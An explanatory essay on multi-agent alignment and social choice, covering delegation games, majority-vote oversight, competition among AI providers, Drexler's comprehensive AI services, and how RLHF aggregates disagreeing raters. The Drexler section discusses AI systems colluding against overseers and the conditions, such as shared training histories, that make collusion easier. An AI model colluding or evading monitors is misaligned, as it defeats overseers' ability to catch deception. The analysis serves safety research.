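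individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance(principal's utilities, agent's utilities)

Identical preferences score 1, and exactly opposite preferences score 0. Individual capability is 1 when an agent makes its best reply to the others and 0 when it makes its worst.

Collective alignment measures how far each agent is from an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare, with more weight on agents that have more at stake. The cars' score of 1/3 uses a simplified distance from the paper's worked example. Collective capability measures how well the agents overcome their selfish incentives. For fully rational agents, a score of 0 guarantees only the welfare of their worst Nash equilibrium, and a score of 1 means the best welfare the game allows. The two cars would score 1 if they took turns.

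Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. With any three held fixed, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. So a developer who knows that every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal cannot infer from that how well the agents will cooperate.

The loss of welfare can be almost total. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In one version, each player gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Betrayal is always the better choice for each player, so perfectly aligned and rational agents end up with 0.01 each and lose 98% of the range between the worst and the ideal welfare. Sourbut and colleagues can bring that figure as close to 100% as they like by changing the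 payoffs.

Even agents that want nearly the same thing can end up with a bad outcome for all of them. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma. In the usual version, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both do well if they both say 100. But if one says 100, the other would rather say 99 and get 101. The first would then rather say 98, and so on, until the only equilibrium is for both to say 2. As the range of numbers grows, the players' preferences become almost identical while the loss approaches the maximum.

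Good cooperation among agents does not guarantee a good outcome for their principals. If every agent wants exactly the opposite of what its principal wants, and the stakes are comparable, a perfectly cooperative group will find the worst possible outcome for the principals.

The paper's main theorem combines these problems into a limit on how far the principals can fall below their best attainable welfare. In simplified form:

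principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × (individual errors + failed cooperation) + miscalibration

The factor r converts the agents' utilities to the principals' scale. *Miscalibration* means the agents give the principals the wrong relative weights. Suppose two assistants have to decide whose owner gets the last medical appointment, which is worth 1 to one owner and 10 to the other. If each assistant counts the appointment as worth 1, each still represents its owner's preferences correctly, since rescaling doesn't change preferences. But they can cooperate perfectly and still give the appointment to the owner who needs it less. When all the terms on the right are zero, the principals get the best welfare available.

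The theorem gives an upper limit, so a bad score on one measure removes the guarantee but doesn't make harm certain. Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games, varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. In games with about ten possible outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. This result gives some support to researchers who put alignment first, though small random games may not resemble real deployments.

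The model is also simple, with one agent per principal and no actions by the principals. Its measures are hard to apply in practice because they require knowing the utilities. Capability is especially difficult to estimate. A developer who tests models only in isolation, however thoroughly, can't learn their collective capability because those tests don't show how well the models would cooperate.

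### Insufficient or unnecessary?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the argument from groups of AI systems to society. Even if an individual system meets an agreed standard of alignment, meeting that standard shows the system is safe to deploy only if it stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If developers need a separate test for the group, the original guarantee has not carried over. A group that passes this second test will then interact with people and institutions, whose incentives change in response to it. Großmann concludes that alignment has to be re-established at each level of organisation.

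One of his examples concerns public consultations. Anyone could already send an agency hundreds of comments, but most people didn't because it took too much work. AI removes most of that work, and the resulting comments can overwhelm agencies designed for the number people would write themselves, even if every assistant writes exactly the comment its user asked for.

The two cars are a counterexample that refutes the claim that aligned agents always form an aligned group. Alignment can still carry over in some cases. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it does when the agents are competent, cooperate fully and give their principals the right weights. Großmann's experimental evidence is weaker than his logical argument. He cites several studies in which groups of AI agents drifted away from their members' preferences or ethical training, but he acknowledges that none of them shows that the individual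 agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

To show that alignment is *unnecessary*, he would need to argue that misaligned agents reliably produce good outcomes, and he doesn't. He calls alignment "an important form of risk control" and wants political and institutional measures to complement it. Good institutions could plausibly get useful work out of AI with slightly misaligned goals, as markets do with selfish people. This is much less plausible for agents that can deceive or disable those institutions. Delegation games also suggest that if agents want the wrong things, making them better at working together can make matters worse for people. Individual alignment therefore becomes more important as groups of agents get better at cooperating.

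The word "re-established" also makes the task sound more repetitive than it is, since a rota for the two cars is useful only if each car will follow it.

### Is this ordinary game theory?

An obvious objection is that none of this is new or specific to AI. Textbooks already cover prisoner's dilemmas and traffic jams, and two loyal chauffeurs would have caused the same congestion as the two cars. Nobody designed RLHF to settle disputes between people who want different things, so it is no more to blame for those disputes than a lawyer who represents a client faithfully is to blame for the lawsuit.

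The objection is mostly right about blame. Sourbut and colleagues note that betrayal is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better ways of cooperating would not be in one. Critch likewise describes preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game so that its players produce good results. But whether or not the alignment tests are at fault, a developer is still wrong to argue that a thousand agents are safe to release together because each has passed its own tests.

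Some of the failures also come from training, and in those cases the choice of technique does affect how the group behaves. The two driving models had no conflict of interest, but fine-tuning gave them incompatible rules. Developers could have trained each model with partners that followed other conventions, or given the models a way to agree on a side.

AI can also change the scale of familiar problems. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because there are limits on how many people can take part and how much they can do, and that AI agents may remove those limits. But AI could also help people negotiate, as Christiano argued, and then monitor the agreements they reach. Which effect is larger will depend partly on why people deploy the agents, and the selfish incentives that drive a conflict also give people a reason to use AI to win it.

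## The case that several agents and overseers make alignment easier

Extra agents and overseers can make a system safer when one person can compare several advisers, or when several people check the same work. This is why courts use juries and homeowners ask for several quotes. Researchers have proved versions of this claim, but each theorem assumes that the agents or overseers differ or compete in a particular way.

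### Majority votes among overseers

The oldest of these results is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group decides by majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of being right and that their mistakes are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. If that probability is above 50%, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

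Suppose five overseers check whether a program is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right 17% of the time, exactly four 36%, and exactly three 31%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if the five always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

The third column below shows an intermediate case, in which the overseers all share a single judgement on half the questions and judge independently on the rest.

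| Number of overseers | Independent, each right 70% | Half of judgements shared, each right 70% | Always err together, each right 70% | Independent, each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 70% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 70% | 25% |

With half of the judgements shared, adding overseers cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because all of them are wrong on the same 15% of questions. The last column shows a risk for scalable oversight, since a larger panel is more likely to be fooled if a persuasive wrong answer fools most overseers.

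The argument depends on overseers making independent errors, and AI overseers are unlikely to be fully independent. Instances of one model share its blind spots, and models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, so how much a panel helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a program has a particular bug. A vote between a blunt answer and a gentle one only shows which style more voters prefer.

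### Choosing among several agents' proposals

A principal with several agents can also ask each of them for a proposal and pick the best. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a principal can do at least as well as with one agent. It builds on *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), which studied principals that cannot pay their agents to behave better.

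The comparison between one agent and several holds the total number of candidate answers fixed. For example, one agent might generate twelve answers, or three agents might generate four each. Every agent submits one answer, and the principal chooses among the submissions. The agents share the same preferences, which may differ from the principal's. For any selection rule the principal could use with one agent, some rule for several agents gives the principal at least as good a result in Nash equilibrium.

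A small example shows why. Suppose there are four candidate answers:

| Answer | Worth to the principal | Worth to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

A single agent holding all four answers submits its favourite, C, and the principal gets 3. If two agents instead hold two answers each and both submit their favourites, whoever holds C still submits it, but the principal can choose the other agent's proposal. The principal then gets 9 if one agent holds both A and D, and 7 otherwise. Competition can help further. If an agent holding A and C gains only by winning and expects its rival to submit B, it will submit A, because C would lose to B.

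Zhu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- *Pareto-optimal play*: an agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and better for one of them.
- *Symmetric agents*: every agent generates the same number of answers, from the same distribution of quality.
- *Non-negative alignment*: the answers that agents value more are not, on average, worth less to the principal.

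Without symmetry, a misaligned "super agent" could submit poor answers that the principal has to accept, and the principal's expected result could fall almost to zero even though much better answers exist. If the agents' preferences are opposed to the principal's, the principal may do no better than the best of the agents' worst answers.

A second part of the theorem guarantees the principal the best candidate any agent generated, provided the agents will accept some loss to themselves. This guarantee is weak because, with three agents, the formula allows a loss of up to about 1.35, while the agents' own scores for answers in the experiments range only from 0 to 1.

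Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of maths problems, with three small language models as agents and a fourth as principal. They measured an agent's preference for an answer by how often it gave that answer when asked repeatedly. Depending on the model and the problem set, play was Pareto-optimal on 89% to 98% of problems, and the agent's and principal's scores were positively correlated on 66% to 93%. The average correlation was positive in every case. The method was 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative tested. Three copies of one model, differing only in how randomly they chose their words, reached 34.4% on competition problems, against 33.4% for the best copy before the competition.

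These are modest gains on a fairly easy test of the assumptions, since a model solving a maths problem has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The results don't show whether non-negative alignment would hold for agents with goals of their own. The theorem also guarantees only that the result is no worse than one agent's. Copies fit the symmetry assumption well, but if they share a blind spot, they may all miss the right answer.

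The proof also measures success by the principal's own ranking. A principal who can't tell good work from bad may do worse with more proposals, because there are more chances for one to look better than it is.

### Competition between AI providers

Even if an AI company knows how to build a model that serves its customers, its aims may differ from theirs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that a customer can still get good advice by choosing among several such companies if some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to the customer's.

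For a user with utility u and providers with utilities U₁ to Uₖ, the condition is that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user could take and every state of the world. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. No provider has to be close to the user's aims individually. Nobody needs to know the weights either, as long as they exist.

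Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each make one of the three available drugs. Each company values the patient's health as the doctor does, but adds 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their utilities is the health benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The extra 0.1 doesn't affect which drug is best, so the biases cancel out and ε is zero.

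In the simplest version of the game, each company commits to a model, and the doctor tests them all and then uses only the best. Suppose she ends up with worse treatment decisions than a perfectly aligned model would give her. Switching to perfect advice would raise the average of the companies' utilities, so at least one company would gain. That company could offer a perfectly aligned model, and the doctor would choose it, so the original situation was not a Nash equilibrium. When the mix is only approximate, by the same argument, the doctor loses at most 2ε relative to a perfectly aligned model.

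Collina and colleagues also prove versions in which the user consults every model before acting, but these need further assumptions about what she can learn from the conversations.

The condition fails when the companies share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. All three companies have reason to favour drugs, so their average overrates every drug by 0.1 compared with no treatment. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1. Similarly, if every provider wants users to spend more time with its product, any mix of their aims will still favour more time. When the condition holds exactly, the providers can't all gain at the user's expense, so they have less reason to collude.

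The guarantee holds only if the diverse agents also compete, each responding to what the others do. In another example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose utilities add up to the judge's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default, and the defence vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then gets an average utility of 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth.

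Real providers might satisfy the condition because they are commercial rivals, like the drug companies. They might also satisfy it if every developer aims at the user's true utility and misses at random. If the errors are independent and have no common direction, they cancel out in a large enough group, much as in Condorcet's theorem. But the group may have to be very large. With ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the paper's formula gives 415 providers. Fewer might be enough, but 415 is far more than the handful of companies at the frontier.

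The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a language model with a common-sense prompt played the user and judged 1,000 moral scenarios, while the same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt played the providers. The best weighted mix of providers had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. In a test with people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did. In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably.

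But these tests measured average error, while the condition as written limits the worst error. A mix can be accurate on most questions and still be badly wrong on an important one. The tests also compared opinions and ratings, not companies' commercial aims. The theorem assumes the user can work out which model serves her best, which is difficult when the models know much more than she does.

### Markets with many users

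*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users who want different things. The outcome then depends on whether providers can offer each user a different AI model. Personalisation could make it easier for a single provider to exploit each user separately, but it lets several providers compete for each user separately.

The *weak* condition in this paper requires each provider's utility to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a non-negative mix of the parts that concern them. If providers also personalise their models, then in every equilibrium every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has the information all the providers share.

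If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the weak condition is not enough. A provider may want to inform one user but dislike what another would do with the information. With a single public model, the provider must inform both or neither, and Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing useful. This problem could affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

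A *strong* condition, together with some technical assumptions, restores the guarantee. It requires a group of providers whose aims are non-negative combinations of what their users want. In tests on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users, the weak condition held fairly well, though less so for some groups. Errors were about 40% larger under the strong condition. Adding a user with unusual preferences can destroy existing users' guarantees if everyone shares the same models, but not if the models are personalised.

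### Many services instead of one general agent

Competition theorems assume a market of AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that developers should prefer to build advanced AI as many systems. At the time, much writing on AI risk was about a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and can together do anything a general agent could. Some of these systems would develop new services, so AI could still speed up its own progress.

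His argument starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single task needs every ability. A translation system, for example, benefits from knowing about history, chemistry and sport, but its job is only to turn one text into another. Building all abilities into one self-modifying agent would therefore add danger with little practical benefit.

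Separate services are also easier to control. Developers can test a component on its own, limit the information it receives, and stop it from carrying memories between tasks. They can have several systems propose solutions and others look for faults, as engineers already do with independent reviews.

Drexler responded to the objection that highly intelligent systems would collude against their overseers. He argued that collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, when any one of them can expose the plan, and when they can't observe most of each other's actions. For example, if each of ten critics has an independent 20% chance of reporting a deception, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If all ten always make the same decision, the chance is still 20%. The overseer needs only one honest critic, provided it can recognise a valid report.

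Drexler calls diversity among the systems "essential to providing independent checks", but he also predicts a practice that may reduce it. He expects developers to pool experience from thousands or millions of deployed agents, train centrally and send the same software back to all of them, as makers of self-driving cars do. This is cheaper, so a company that wants independent critics may have to pay extra for them. It also lets developers correct a newly discovered mistake everywhere at once, but it gives the agents a common history, which he lists among the conditions that make collusion easier.

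He was also cautious about how much safety the services model provides. He wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the same services would make general agents easier to build. He thought people would probably build such agents unless someone prevented it. Connected services might also behave like an agent that nobody designed, so he recommended studying them with both ordinary engineering and models of agents.

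## Can one reward model stand for many people's judgements?

Condorcet's theorem doesn't help when raters judge a chatbot's tone, its politics or how much risk it should take, because they can disagree about these without anyone being wrong. RLHF still fits a single reward to all their comparisons. Pooling averages out random errors if those are the only reason the raters differ, but if they want different things, the pooled score is a compromise whose balance depends on a statistical formula.

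Some disagreement between raters doesn't reflect a difference in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot or read the same question in different ways. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers should therefore check raters for consistency before deciding how to combine their judgements. But people with stable views also disagree, and most of the theory is about that kind of disagreement.

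### One score for two groups

Suppose 70% of raters score answer A 1 unit above answer B, and 30% score B 5 units above A. Each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF assumes, but with their own scores.

| Group | Share of raters | Preference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | A by 1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | B by 5 | 0.7% |

In the pooled data, A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4% of comparisons and B wins 48.6%. The single lead that best fits those figures is ln(0.514/0.486), or about 0.06 in A's favour. But B has the higher average utility, since A's average lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

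The reward model gets this wrong because the formula turns the strength of a preference into a probability, which can't exceed 100%. The minority already chooses B 99.3% of the time, so even if they preferred B by 500 units, A's share would fall only to 51.2%, and the reward model would still score A higher.

More data would not help, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.055 would produce the same 51.4%, and for them A is the better answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ambiguity arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer is not a linear function of the difference in utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a similar result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for raters who always choose the answer they prefer. No method can always recover the ranking by average utility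 from these raters' comparisons, however many there are.

One could argue that A is the right choice because most people prefer it. The claim that B is better depends on comparing how strongly different people prefer things, which is inferred here from how consistently they choose. A careful rater with a mild preference can look the same as a careless rater with a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Still, a developer who wants high average satisfaction can't assume that RLHF delivers it.

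Training can also turn a small lead in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(lead/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.02, the lead of 0.055 makes the odds about 16 to 1. The model then gives A about 94% of the time, although raters were split almost evenly.

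Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

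They also proved that the fitted ranking does match average utility under certain conditions. The main one is that raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This is plausible if raters differ mostly by random error. It fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions about that information vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice.

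### Borda count

With two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to whichever one wins more comparisons. With three or more, it follows the Borda voting rule, which ranks answers by *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward fitting produces this ranking if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score.

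Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted reward model ranks answers by their observed average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate.

In the next example, each entry is the percentage of raters who prefer the answer on the left to the answer at the top.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
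|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| **B** | 40 | – | 70 | 55 |
| **C** | 45 | 30 | – | 37.5 |

A comes first. If the developer then adds a paraphrase of C, and raters treat it just as they treat C, A's average becomes (60 + 55 + 55)/3 = 56.7 and B's becomes (40 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60. B now comes first, although no rater has changed their mind and a majority still prefers A to each of the others.

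Language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so this could happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It removes the problem, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

Borda count has some appeal for a chatbot that serves everyone, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. Few developers have probably chosen it deliberately. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. This produces a different rule, called Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote.

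### When every rater prefers one answer and the model prefers the other

Social choice theory tests voting rules against *axioms*, or properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward fitting:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, so does the reward model.
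- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the model adopts it.

Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Ge and colleagues proved that reward fitting can violate both axioms when the reward is *linear*, meaning that it is a sum of an answer's features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The result covers the Bradley-Terry formula and a broad family of alternatives.

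A reward model can reverse a preference that all raters share. Suppose 60% of raters like long answers and 40% like short ones. All of them also slightly prefer answers with more sources, but care more about length. If one answer is a page longer than another and has the same number of sources, 60% prefer it. If it is two pages longer and has one extra source, 60% still prefer it. A 60–40 split corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.41, so the first comparison makes a page worth 0.41. Two pages should then be worth 0.82, but the difference in the second comparison is also 0.41. The model can fit both comparisons only by making a source worth −0.41.

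This example works only if raters hardly ever compare answers that differ in their sources alone, since those comparisons would correct the mistake. Ge and colleagues show that the failure can occur even when raters compare every pair equally often. Real reward models are large neural networks and can represent much more than a weighted sum of fixed features, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. The theorem shows that a violation is possible for some sets of answers and raters, but not how often violations occur in real reward models.

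Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on Copeland's count of majority wins and adds the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. The rule needs this addition because, as they proved, any linear rule based only on majority preferences violates Pareto optimality. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes their rule as combinatorial, which makes it a less natural fit for ordinary reward training, where a model learns by reducing a smooth measure of error in small steps.

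### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility an alignment method can lose. It puts each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the best achievable average utility by the average the method achieves. The method's *distortion* is this ratio in the worst case. A perfect method has a distortion of 1, and a method that can lose half the achievable utility has a distortion of 2.

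The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), or 99.3% when β is 5. If each person supplies a single comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. In this population, 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Every comparison comes out 50–50, because the few people with strong views exactly balance the many with weak ones. A's average utility is 0.048 and every other answer's is 0.019, but no method can identify A from the comparisons.

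The 70–30 example fits the same scale. With β = 5, the majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. A's average utility is 0.14 and B's is 0.30, so choosing A loses slightly more than half of the available utility.

RLHF's guarantee is weaker than the best possible one. Without a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, but for large β it can reach at least about β, twice the best possible guarantee. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with β, because the reward model fits common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones, and the limit may then force the trained model to choose between two answers that raters seldom compared. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that requires a large mismatch between the answers raters see and those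 the starting model tends to give, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

The same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to users' votes. A model can top the leaderboard even though another would be more useful to the average user.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign to the developer that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data, such as who was judging.

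They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. One version of the method attributed 11% of the variation in scores to missing information when trained on the helpfulness data alone and 23% when trained on the harmlessness data alone. The figure rose to 47% when it was trained on both, which showed that the method had detected the mix of two standards.

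They then used the reward models to judge responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 13.4% when it used a score near the bottom of each response's range, but for 32.1% when it used the average score, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. With that scoring, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

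This is useful for finding disagreement, and caution is a sensible response when the dispute is about safety. It is less clear what to do when half the raters want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one. The method also learns from anonymous comparisons, so it can't show how strongly the raters feel in the 70–30 example.

### Protecting the worst-off

A developer can also aim to make the least satisfied person or group as well off as possible, as the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF does. This requires knowing what each group wants, which a developer can't learn from one comparison per person. If responses A and B each win half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal-sized groups may have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these populations under fairly mild conditions, provided the data shows which comparisons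 came from the same person.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) developed a more flexible version in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They measure how much better or worse off each person is than if the model chose between two answers by tossing a coin. The developer sets a minimum for this measure, then maximises average utility while keeping everyone at or above it. They show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

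In the 70–30 example, always giving B leaves each member of the majority 0.5 worse off than a coin toss and each member of the minority 2.5 better off, for an average gain of 0.4. A floor of −0.5 allows the model to give B, but a floor of 0 requires it to toss the coin, which eliminates the average gain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on real choices, including those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both RLHF and maximising average utility left some of these people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average utility, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. The calculation assumes that a known set of features captures what people care about. Somebody also has to choose the floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues treat as a governance question.

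### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning models how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than giving each answer a score. It then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two policies compete to produce the answer raters prefer.

Nash learning helps when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle of this kind to show that the answer RLHF favours depends on which pairs the developer collected. If raters compared only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores would imply that 80% prefer A to C, although only a third do. Nash learning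 needs data on all three pairs, and with that data it gives each answer a third of the time.

In the earlier example with the paraphrase, Nash learning always chooses A, even if copies of C are added, because A beats every other answer.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible from anonymous single comparisons, with or without a limit on drift. Their proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. It could do so with a much lower average utility only because the Bradley-Terry formula understates strong preferences, and this can account for a difference only up to the factor given earlier.

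Nash learning has also had encouraging results in experiments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a text-summarisation test in which one version won 59.8% of comparisons against RLHF. The drawback is that training requires solving a two-player game, which is harder than maximising a fixed score.

Even so, Nash learning chooses A in the 70–30 example, because A wins 51.4% of comparisons. Nash learning has the best guarantee for average utility that this kind of data allows, but that guarantee still permits a large loss. It also doesn't cover how the loss is divided among people, and in the example the minority gets none of what it wants. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem by studying guarantees for separate groups.

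### Raters who compete for influence

All these results assume honest raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a developer combines their answers may have reasons to answer dishonestly.

Borda count makes it easy for a few raters to change which answer comes first by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate against the other two answers is 75.5% and B's is 74.5%, so A comes first. If three of B's supporters falsely rank C, everyone's last choice, above A, then A's average falls to 74% and B comes first.

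Fickinger and colleagues studied this kind of problem in multi-principal assistance games, where one robot helps several people who each have a private reward function. In the version they analyse most closely, each person first demonstrates a task. The robot infers what each person wants and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Unlike in the one-person game, the players don't share a goal, since each person wants the robot to favour them.

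A 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what any design can do about this. A procedure is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that, when people's preferences can take any form, every straightforward procedure either limits the possible outcomes to two, lets one person's choice decide, or uses a lottery to pick between procedures like these. Drawing one rater at random and following their wishes is straightforward, but a procedure that weighs everyone's views on three or more outcomes generally isn't.

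Fickinger and colleagues showed that manipulation isn't hard to work out under a common method of learning from demonstrations, in which the robot matches the average behaviour it has seen. Difficulty therefore can't be relied on to keep manipulation rare with this method. Suppose three people show a robot how long to clean. Two clean for 30 minutes, and the third wants the robot to clean for 50. The third person can bring the average to 50 by cleaning for 3 × 50 − 60 = 90 minutes. Real tasks have many features and physical limits, but the best manipulation is still the solution to a least-squares problem. A computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the task.

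Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Tay's users were not paid raters, and they wanted entertainment more than lasting influence, but the case still shows that people will feed a system extreme examples when they face no penalty for it.

### Making demonstrations costly to fake

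The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that matters to the people doing it. For example, someone who tries to influence a robot by cleaning for 90 minutes has to give up that time. Fickinger and colleagues weight each person's reward from their own demonstration by w, relative to their reward from what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and w is greater than M, every procedure becomes straightforward. For a single decision, someone who lies loses at least one unit of direct reward, and the weight makes that loss larger than anything the robot could give in return.

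Smaller weights also help. In one example, three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles a tie. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose your utilities for the three options are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for the second and third options. Voting honestly creates a three-way tie, which gives you an average utility of 1/3. Voting for the second option gives you 0.4, so you do better by voting dishonestly.

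Now suppose you also receive the option you vote for, with a weight of 1. Voting honestly is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Lying is still better if you value your top two options almost equally, for example at 0.46 and 0.44. Over all possible utilities, someone might gain by voting strategically in 1/9 of cases, down from 1/3 before this change.

Ordinary RLHF has a weight close to zero, since a rater loses nothing by clicking on the worse answer. Developers could instead learn from what people do in their own work, and Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have behaved better if it had learned from work accounts. But a demonstration usually shows only a person's favourite option. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person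 would demonstrate it.

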